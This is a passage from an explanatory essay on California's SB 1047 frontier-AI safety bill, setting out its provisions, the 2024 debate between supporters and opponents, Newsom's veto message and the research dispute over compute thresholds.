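# Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his later record on AI bills

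## What SB 1047 would have required

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting among other things that it regulated models based on their size and not on how people use them. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law on the same class of models, and in 2026 he moved toward outside audits and shutdown powers, both of which had been in SB 1047.

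Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represented San Francisco in the state Senate, wrote SB 1047. He called it a "commonsense measure" that put into law what the large AI companies had already promised to do, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Newsom, also a Democrat, has been governor since January 2019, and his second and last term ends in January 2027. He was previously mayor of San Francisco and then lieutenant governor.

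### How a California bill becomes law

California's legislature has an Assembly of 80 members and a Senate of 40. An ordinary bill needs a majority of the full membership in each house (41 and 21 votes), so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If the second house changes the text, the first house must vote to accept the changes. The agreed text, known as the enrolled bill, then goes to the governor.

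The governor can sign a bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. For most of the year he has twelve days to decide, but for the many bills passed in the last days of a session, the deadline is 30 September in even-numbered years and roughly mid-October in odd-numbered ones. In 2024 the session ended on 31 August and Newsom finished acting on bills on 30 September, according to the news outlet CalMatters (2024). He vetoed nearly 16% of the about 1,200 bills passed that year, compared with 15% in 2023 and under 8% in 2021. His usual reasons were that a bill was bad policy, redundant, or might cost too much.

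A governor who vetoes a bill must return it to the house where it began, with a written statement of objections called a veto message. Governors sometimes attach a signing message to a bill they approve, to explain how they read it or to ask the legislature for a follow-up bill. The signing message does not change the text of the law.

The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, which means 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. It had not done so for more than forty years when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and it did not override this veto either. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), an online record of the bill's progress, lists the bill's status as "Failed" and the last action as the veto's return to the Senate.

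The Senate passed an early version 32 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), though press counts differ. Seven Democrats voted no and two Republicans voted yes. Of the 77 members who had answered the roll that morning, 13 cast no vote on the bill. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The final Senate vote exceeded the number needed to override a veto, but the Assembly vote was six short. The bill reached Newsom's office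 on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), leaving him three weeks to decide.

### Which models the bill covered

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. SB 1047 set a more precise test, based on the amount of computation used to train a model.

A model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs a piece of text through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and nudges the weights to shrink the error, over and over. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is one operation, and the total over the whole training run is a standard measure of a model's size. Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

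operations ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of word fragments in the training text)

Training takes about 6 operations per weight for each fragment of text. Two of these (one multiplication and one addition) happen when the fragment passes through the model, and about four more happen when the computer works out the corrections. Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion fragments therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Training a small model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion fragments takes about 8 × 10^22, less than a thousandth as many.

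The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have defined a "covered model" as one whose training took both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. Developers would have had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost, using average cloud prices when training began. From 1 January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the number of operations by regulation and updated it every year. The $100 million threshold would have stayed in the statute and risen only with inflation. The agency could therefore have raised or lowered the compute threshold, but it could not have extended the definition to newly trained models that cost less than the statutory amount.

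The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on extra data, often to suit it to a particular job. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties that came with it. Lighter changes produced a "covered model derivative", as did copying the model unchanged or combining a copy with other software. The original developer's safety duties extended to these derivatives. Read literally, though, the definition included a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so it left out the cheapest fine-tunes. This may have been deliberate or a drafting error.

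### What counted as a critical harm

The duties all revolved around "critical harm", which a covered model or a derivative had to cause or "materially enable". The California Legislature listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for;
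- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill did not specify a number for "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information a model gave out if an ordinary person could reasonably find that information elsewhere in public. It also excluded harm from a model running together with other software, unless the model had materially contributed to what that software could do.

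### What developers had to do

Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers such as foreign intelligence services, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test whether the model, or a modified version of it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Senior staff had to be responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and the attorney general could ask for the full version.

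The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which the press and the bill's critics usually called a kill switch. This meant stopping the model's training and every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own machines. The protocol had to describe when the developer would carry out a shutdown, and the developer had to consider whether a sudden one might itself disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill did not give any official the authority to order a shutdown, although the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

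The developer had a second set of duties before releasing a model or using it for anything beyond training and testing. It had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It also had to take reasonable care that people could trace the model's actions back to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

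From 1 January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor would have seen unredacted material and written a report listing any failures, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the report. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the attorney general, including an estimate of the risk that the safety protocol would be inadequate.

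The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. An incident was an event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt, in one of four ways: a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of the controls on it, or unauthorized use of it to cause critical harm.

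The bill's whistleblower rules were broader than its other provisions. A developer of a covered model could not have stopped employees from taking safety concerns to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, or punished them for doing so. Employees would have been protected even if the company had broken no law, and even if the dangerous model was too small to be a covered model. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers would have had the same protection. Companies would also have had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give monthly updates to the person who complained.

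### Computing providers, the board and the attorney general

The bill would have put duties on anyone operating a large computing cluster, because few companies own enough hardware to train a model of this size and many rent it. It defined such a cluster partly by a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would need about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer meant to train one. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the computers the customer was using.

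A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the Government Operations Agency's regulations on thresholds and audits and its guidance on preventing critical harm. The governor would have chosen five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. Members could not have held a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

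An earlier, stricter version would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the agency and required developers to certify their compliance to it under penalty of perjury. Amendments in August 2024 removed the division and the perjury clause and had developers send their paperwork to the attorney general instead, according to successive bill summaries collected by CalMatters. The same amendments moved the first audits from 2028 to 2026.

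The attorney general would have been mainly responsible for enforcement and could have sued for damages, injunctions and civil penalties. The largest penalties applied to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. These could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the $100 million line. Penalties for cluster operators and auditors were capped at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one, and $10 million in total for related violations. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously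 the developer had investigated the risks.

### Model-based and use-based rules

SB 1047 was a model-based rule, meaning it would have imposed duties on developers based on the size and cost of their models. Under a use-based rule, the duties depend on what people use an AI system for, whatever its size.

Suppose a company buys a small program that ranks job applicants by their résumés, and the program cost a few thousand dollars to train. SB 1047 would have imposed no duties on the maker or the employer, because the program is far below the bill's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. A use-based rule on hiring software would cover the program because it helps decide who gets a job. Such a rule might require the employer to test the program for bias or to tell applicants that software had ranked them.

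If a developer planned to offer a model well over both of SB 1047's thresholds only as a writing aid, the hiring rule would not apply unless someone used the model to screen applicants. SB 1047 would have applied from before training began, when the developer might not yet know how customers would use the model.

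## The 2024 argument over whether the bill aimed at the wrong risks

Wiener published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 and introduced the full bill in February 2024. Its official sponsors, the outside groups that helped shape it and campaigned for it, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Sunny Gandhi, vice president of Encode Justice, a youth organization, told Fortune (2024) in July that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive. Most of the letters and articles discussed below date from August, when the bill was nearing its final vote.

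Opponents made three main claims against SB 1047: that the harms AI was already causing mattered more than possible catastrophes, that rules should be based on how AI is used, and that the bill would hurt innovation, especially open-source work. These claims are independent, so someone could think a catastrophe quite likely and still expect the bill to drive companies out of California. Few opponents said that the state should leave AI alone.

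### Hypothetical and demonstrable risks

Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made the fullest case for focusing on present harms. In a 7 August letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, but ample evidence that discrimination and misinformation were already hurting people.

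Lofgren also argued that the science of AI safety was in its infancy. Developers had no standard test that could reliably show whether a model was able to cause a "critical harm", and the bill relied on guidance that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not finished. This argument is better than her first because it holds even if the danger is real. But it counts more against strict liability than against a duty to investigate, since the lack of a good test doesn't show that a model is safe. She asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study, though she supported its whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for research.

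In her letter, she supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), issued that September, uses the same words to describe federal guidance then in preparation. Newsom's staff may have drawn on her letter, but the phrase is ordinary enough that the match could be a coincidence.

A day before Lofgren's letter, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* in Fortune. Li (2024) wrote that she was most alarmed that the bill did not address harms such as bias and deepfakes. Instead, it set "an arbitrary threshold" of computing power or cost.

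The article was influential in Washington. On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill, a request that Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* described as rare. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, later opposed the bill too. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that the House members' letter and Pelosi's statement both cited Li prominently without mentioning that she had founded a billion-dollar AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was fighting the bill. Li's tie to the firm is a reason to check her claims, but it does not make them false.

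Pelosi said less about which risks mattered. In a late-August radio interview reported by KQED, she called the bill "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed" and spoke of California as the birthplace of AI. She denied that her position was related to a possible race between Wiener and her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress.

The complaint about present harms also came from people without close ties to the industry. CalMatters reported that Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was disappointed that the bill left out threats to civil rights.

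### Regulating applications and not technology

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI and manages an AI investment fund, had been making a different argument since the spring. *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024) defines a technology as a tool that people can apply in many ways, and an application as a particular product built with it. Ng's example of a technology is an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor, and that if the law held motor makers liable for bombs, they would either close or make motors too weak to be useful. Ng concluded that safety is a property of applications, not models, a point he credited to the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

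He repeated the argument in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024) on 29 August, a day after the Assembly vote. He called regulating a general-purpose technology the bill's "fundamental mistake". He also shared Lofgren's view of the risks, warning Newsom against "fear-mongering about AI's hypothetical harms".

The analogy works well for hiring software or medical devices, which companies build for a known purpose and regulators can inspect, but less well for the harms SB 1047 listed. If someone uses a general chatbot to get help with a biological weapon, no manufacturer has turned the model into a separate product, and the only "application" is that person's conversation. A use-based rule could punish the person afterward, but only the company that trained the model is in a position to prevent the harm. Ng would presumably reply that the company cannot prevent it either. He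 pointed out that users could remove the safety training from open models by fine-tuning them, and could trick closed models into giving harmful answers.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) reached a similar conclusion based on existing law. In a letter to Wiener of 2 August, the firm wrote that regulation of technology normally begins when a product reaches consumers, and that this had helped American companies succeed. Federal law already made it a crime to build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, so the firm saw little to gain from a law that targeted AI "rather than penalizing bad conduct".

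In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, copied to Newsom, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security. It said states could write targeted rules on problems such as bias in hiring and deepfakes. The company also said it supported the bill's focus on developing frontier systems safely. Newsom did not fully accept OpenAI's argument. In his veto message, he rejected the idea that California had no role in regulating catastrophic risks.

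### Innovation, startups and open models

Every major opponent said the bill would slow innovation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that it would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Meta also opposed it. According to Michigan Public (2024), trade groups representing Meta and Google lobbied against the bill alongside OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, arguing that it would slow AI development and stifle young companies.

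Wiener answered that leaving California would achieve nothing, because the duties would apply to any developer doing business there. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, writing that the bill's text did not mention doing business in California and that the law presumes a state's rules stop at its borders, so developers could avoid the burdens by moving out. Even if Wiener was right, a company could have kept its products out of the state. Lofgren cited the precedent of Meta, which had recently withheld some advanced models from Europe because of the rules there.

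The sharpest dispute concerned open-source models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and change them. Lofgren noted that small companies depended on models that larger ones had released. She expected such releases to stop if the original developers were liable for what strangers did with their models. A month earlier, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, had advised against restricting open models for the time being.

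Li and Lofgren criticized the bill's kill switch requirement. Li predicted that it would "devastate the open-source community" because programmers would not build on software that someone else could delete. Wiener replied that the requirement applied only to copies in the developer's possession, but Andreessen Horowitz read the early August draft as covering every large model, whether or not the developer still controlled it. The enrolled bill limited the requirement in the way Wiener had described.

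Mark Lemley, a law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, said that developers who release their code cannot track the changes other people make to it, and that complying with the bill would still be a significant burden for them after the amendments. The developer's safety duties extended to many modified copies, so a cautious company might well have kept its largest models closed.

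The claim about startups was weaker. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the $100 million threshold offered little protection because several startups in its portfolio had raised more than that to train models. But the threshold applied to the cost of training a single model, not to the money a company raised. The firm also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, up from none sixteen months earlier, and expected the number of covered models to triple within a year. But the bill used 3 × 10^25 as its threshold for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The three models (Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4) came from original training runs, for which the threshold was 10^26. The firm had stronger objections to the draft's lack of a minimum cost for fine-tuning and its threat of perjury charges against executives, and the final bill resolved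 both.

Li and Andreessen Horowitz called the compute threshold arbitrary because they feared it would catch too many developers as costs and computing power changed. Newsom instead objected that the bill left out smaller, specialized models. The law firm Covington & Burling quoted him as saying these could be "equally or even more dangerous" than the models the bill covered. That argument does not appear in the letters and articles described here from Lofgren, Li, Ng, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz.

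The table shows who made which claim. A blank means that the claim does not appear in the statements discussed above.

| Opponent | Present harms matter more | Rules should follow uses | Harm to innovation or open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lofgren | Yes | | Yes |
| Pelosi | | | Yes |
| Li | Yes | | Yes |
| Ng | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | | Partly: for state laws | Yes |
| Meta | | | Yes, through trade groups |
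| Andreessen Horowitz | | Yes | Yes |

### Did the opponents support bills on present harms?

Some of the people who said present harms mattered more also supported laws against them. Ng praised the U.S. Senate for passing the Defiance Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and the Federal Trade Commission for acting against fake product reviews. Representative Ro Khanna, who also signed the House members' letter, said in a statement printed by Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* that he had been pushing for rules on deepfakes, misinformation and the treatment of workers. OpenAI supported AB 3211, a California bill on labeling AI-generated content.

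Neither Lofgren's letter nor Li's article endorsed any of the California bills then pending on the harms they named. Andreessen Horowitz proposed no new law on present harms in its letter and mostly argued that existing law was enough. Wiener told Lofgren that a number of the technology companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the state's bills on present harms, but he did not name the companies or the bills, so the charge is hard to check. One loose example is Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, which that year opposed SB 976, a bill to limit addictive social media feeds for children.

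### The supporters' answer

Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, first disputing that the risks were hypothetical. He wrote that the bill was about new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid or the banks, and that whether AI might one day end humanity was a separate debate. OpenAI, Anthropic and NIST had all identified chemical and biological weapons as an area of concern. His description of the bill was fair, but it did not fully answer Lofgren's point, because identifying a risk to test for does not show that a company's models pose it.

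His second answer addressed the supposed choice between present and future harms. Congress often packs many proposals on a subject into one large bill, he said, while California's legislature considers them one at a time and rarely expects a single bill to solve everything. Members had introduced more than 50 AI bills that session, and about 30 were still advancing. He listed nine of them, covering sexual deepfakes, AI-generated child abuse images, deceptive election material, digital copies of dead performers, the labeling and detection of AI-generated content, and software that makes decisions about people (AB 2930). The Los Angeles Times editorial board (2024) agreed, writing that good bills on immediate misuse did not remove the need to prevent future harms.

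This reasoning is hard to fault. Nothing in SB 1047 would have stopped the legislature from passing a deepfake law or Newsom from signing one. The opponents could have answered that lawmakers' time and political capital are limited, and two of Wiener's nine bills, on labeling and on automated decisions, did fail to pass. But neither Lofgren nor Li offered evidence that SB 1047 was crowding out other bills. They showed that California needed more laws than this one, but justifying a veto requires something else, such as proof that the bill would do damage.

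The supporters also disputed how much evidence a legislature needs before it acts. Wiener wrote that if lawmakers waited until safety standards were completely clear, they would never pass anything. *Setting the Record Straight*, the supporters' later reply to the House Democrats, rejects the idea that society should wait for "perfect information about risk" and notes that many leading laboratories had already agreed to do the kind of testing the bill required.

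Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on the methods behind modern AI, both signed a letter urging Newsom to support the bill. Bengio answered Li in Fortune on 15 August, in an article that Wiener's office helped to place. In *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) called the requirements a "bare minimum". He also used a present harm to argue for early precautions. People were using an open-source model on a massive scale to generate child pornography, against the developer's terms of use, and nobody could take the model back because it was already public. The example supports his point that a release is irreversible, but it supports SB 1047 less well, because open image generators of the time generally cost far less than $100 million to train and the bill would not have covered them.

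Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, responded in *Dear Fei-Fei* to Li's complaint that no developer can foresee every use of a model. He wrote that the bill did not require developers to do so, only to put in place reasonable safeguards against a short list of very serious harms.

In July, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the legislature that it would support the bill only if amended, and asked for less enforcement before any harm had occurred. After the August amendments, it wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but said it was not certain. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, called the bill "a tough call" and said California should probably pass it. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) described Anthropic and Musk as cautious supporters.

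The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also supported the bill. Its president, Fran Drescher, signed a letter urging Newsom to approve it, as did the actor Mark Hamill and the director J.J. Abrams. Actors had an obvious interest in the bills on digital copies of performers, and the union evidently saw no conflict between those and a law on catastrophic risk.

### Newsom's remarks of 17 September

Newsom gave his first detailed public view of the bill twelve days before the veto, on stage with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at its Dreamforce conference. He wanted regulation that "supports risk taking, but not recklessness", according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024), and said this bill made that balance difficult. He feared its "outsized impact" and a "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers. He said he had to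 weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones, and added: "I can't solve for everything. What can we solve for?"

Newsom was also thinking about the state's economy. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) quotes him as saying, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," and describing some of the other AI bills awaiting his signature as "more surgical". On the same stage, he signed several bills against deceptive AI content in elections.

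By mid-September Newsom was using Lofgren's distinction between hypothetical and demonstrable risks, and he shared the opponents' fear for open-source work. Andreessen Horowitz had warned of a "chilling effect" in its August letter. But he also told the same audience that he felt a deep responsibility to address the "more extreme concerns" about AI, which he said many of its strongest promoters shared.

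### Lobbying of the governor's office

Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying the legislature, the governor's office and state agencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). That sum covered SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, so the share spent on this bill is unknown. ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* reported that many AI companies worked alongside the California Chamber of Commerce to sway Newsom and lawmakers. According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of Andreessen Horowitz's campaign, the firm hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist.

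Newsom also had older ties to the industry. Benioff is godfather to his oldest child. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against the 2021 recall attempt. Yet industry opposition did not always stop him from signing a bill. In September 2024, he signed SB 976 over the objections of Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, another technology trade group.

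Supporters of SB 1047 also had access to Newsom. Backstage at Dreamforce, he listened to two leaders in AI argue for and against signing the bill. A few days before the veto, he said of the bill that "it depends on who the last person on the call was".

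## The veto message of 29 September 2024, argument by argument

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on a Sunday, one day before his deadline, and gave his reasons in a three-page letter to the state Senate. The letter opens with praise for the state's AI industry and for other AI bills that lawmakers had sent him that year. Newsom then asked whether California should decide which models to regulate by the cost and amount of computation that went into them, or judge a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors".

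Newsom made three main objections to the bill. He said it covered only the largest models and so missed smaller ones that might be just as dangerous (the size objection). He also said it ignored where and how people used an AI system (the deployment objection) and did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading (the evidence objection).

News reports differed on whether Newsom considered the bill too narrow or too broad. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he faulted it for targeting only large and expensive models, while JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) gave the opposite reason in its headline. His veto message partly supports both readings, because he complained that the bill missed dangerous small models and burdened harmless uses of large ones.

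### What Newsom conceded

Newsom agreed with much of Wiener's case. He wrote that the state could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, that safety protocols "must be adopted", and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He also wrote that a law for California alone "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, as long as it was based on evidence and science.

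Given these concessions, Newsom was disputing the form the law should take, not claiming that catastrophic risk is science fiction or that only Washington should deal with it. He called for safety protocols, but a safety protocol was the main thing SB 1047 required. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill and writes about AI on the blog thezvi, found it hard to reconcile that call with the veto.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more diplomatic. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted, he described the core of the bill as mandatory safety policies and some way of checking that companies follow them, and welcomed Newsom's interest in working out the right rules.

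### The size objection

Newsom's argument about size runs roughly like this:

1. SB 1047 covers only the largest and most expensive models.
2. Smaller, specialized models may turn out to be as dangerous, or more so.
3. If the bill became law, people might wrongly believe that the state had the danger under control.
4. So the bill is a poor way to protect the public, and he should not sign it.

The claim about coverage is correct, and some serious researchers shared the forecast about small models in 2024. But together the two claims don't justify a veto. A law that covers only large models leaves small ones as unregulated as they were before. If Newsom wanted both covered, he could have signed the bill and used his signing message to ask for another one, but his veto left both uncovered.

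The argument therefore depends on what Newsom called a "false sense of security". A partial law may persuade voters and legislators that they have dealt with a problem, so they never pass a second bill to cover the rest. But this justifies a veto only if the complacency would do more harm than the duties on large models would do good, and Newsom gave no evidence that it would.

The same worry applies to almost any law that deals with part of a problem. AB 2655, which Newsom had signed that month, requires only online platforms with at least one million users in California to remove or label deceptive election content (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Voters might falsely conclude that smaller sites were safe too, but Newsom evidently did not think that was a reason to veto the bill.

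Supporters of SB 1047 doubted that Newsom meant his argument that the bill did too little about small models. Scott Alexander wrote in *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that nobody wanted the bill rejected for that reason. He wrote that opponents had demanded guarantees that only big companies would carry the costs, and supporters had gladly given them. Mowshowitz thought a lower threshold would have made a veto more likely. Given what Newsom had said at Dreamforce, that is probably right. The argument could still be sound, however, even if Newsom didn't mean it.

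### Small models and innovation

Newsom's sentence about small models ends with an unclear phrase about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public good. He presumably meant that the bill would slow innovation while missing the dangerous small models. Twelve days earlier, he had worried about a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. Startups, academics and open-source programmers mostly build smaller models, so a bill that covered smaller models would have applied to many more of these developers.

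Specialized biology models are probably the best example of small models that could be dangerous. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, and that the cost shrinks in proportion to the number of operations. A run at the biology threshold would therefore cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. SB 1047 had no biology threshold, so Newsom had found a real gap, but closing it would have meant regulating academics and small firms.

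In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Those criticisms are consistent if training cost is a bad measure of danger and Newsom wanted the law to cover different models, not simply more of them. A city that required smoke alarms only in houses worth over a million dollars would likewise burden the owners of many safe new houses and miss most of the firetraps. But Newsom then needed to explain which small models the law should cover and what their developers should have to do, and he explained neither.

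### The 2024 dispute over compute thresholds

Researchers were arguing that summer about how well training compute tracks danger. Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in a July 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calling the existing ones "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere sells language models to businesses, so it had an interest in where governments set thresholds. It summarized her case for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*.

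Hooker's main evidence was the progress of small models. Among models with up to 13 billion weights on a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores roughly doubled in two years, from an average of 39% to 77%. Aya 23, a model with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion. She credited better training data and techniques that add little or no training compute, such as letting a model look things up or reason step by step. Research that she and her critics cited estimated the gain from such improvements at 5 to 20 times.

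She also argued that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which size. Scaling laws, which describe how models improve with compute, predict how well a model guesses the next piece of a text. They predict much less reliably whether it can do something specific, such as help to design a virus. No government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over some other number. She thought risk comes more from the whole system people use, which may combine several models with other tools, than from any one model.

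Newsom's size and deployment objections resemble Hooker's points, though nothing in his letter shows that he or his staff had read her. Her evidence is limited because leaderboard scores measure general ability, not danger, and a small new model that beats a large old one may still be far behind a large new one. The number of weights is also only one factor in training compute.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, wrote that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance", but they agreed with her that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute usually makes a model better at prediction, better prediction usually makes it more capable, and a more capable model is usually riskier, but each of these relationships is only approximate.

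Heim and Koessler favored compute thresholds anyway, mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. A company using a given set of techniques can't reduce compute to avoid the law without making its model worse. Capability tests track danger better, and user numbers identify the most widely used models, but neither is available before the model exists.

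They therefore recommended a compute threshold only as an "initial filter". Regulators would use it to pick out models for closer examination, and the safeguards a developer needed would depend mostly on the results. They added that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. A rule against bias in hiring, for example, should depend on the application.

Hooker and her critics agreed on more than their tone suggests. She proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover the top 5 to 10% of models on an index of several measures, much as the European Union sets its poverty line at 60% of median income. Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to update their thresholds and add other measures. They and Hooker still disagreed about whether compute was good enough as an initial filter. Heim and Koessler had the better argument on that point in 2024, because Hooker's index would have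 required scores for many models before anyone could decide which to examine.

Later work has given Hooker's side more support. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a threshold could become as powerful as one above it by using extra computation when it runs.

### Computation or "actual risks"

SB 1047 worked largely as the kind of filter Heim and Koessler described. Its thresholds decided which developers had to test their models, but the ban on release depended on the risk that remained. Newsom asked whether to count computations or evaluate actual risks, but the bill did both.

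Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the following month in reply to his letter, points out that a state without a threshold must still decide which models to evaluate. If it evaluated all of them, startups would have to pay for expensive tests on models that almost certainly could not help anyone build a weapon. The state could not have measured risk directly instead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes risk estimates as "still highly unreliable".

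The bill did differ from Heim and Koessler's proposal in one way that helps Newsom's case. They wanted developers to be able to drop precautions that proved unnecessary, and the EU's AI Act lets a company argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it is above the threshold. SB 1047's definition of a covered model had no such exception, so a developer would have had to keep paying for annual audits and reviews even if its model proved harmless.

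### The deployment objection and "basic functions"

The deployment objection has this form:

1. The danger of an AI system depends on whether people use it in high-risk environments, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.
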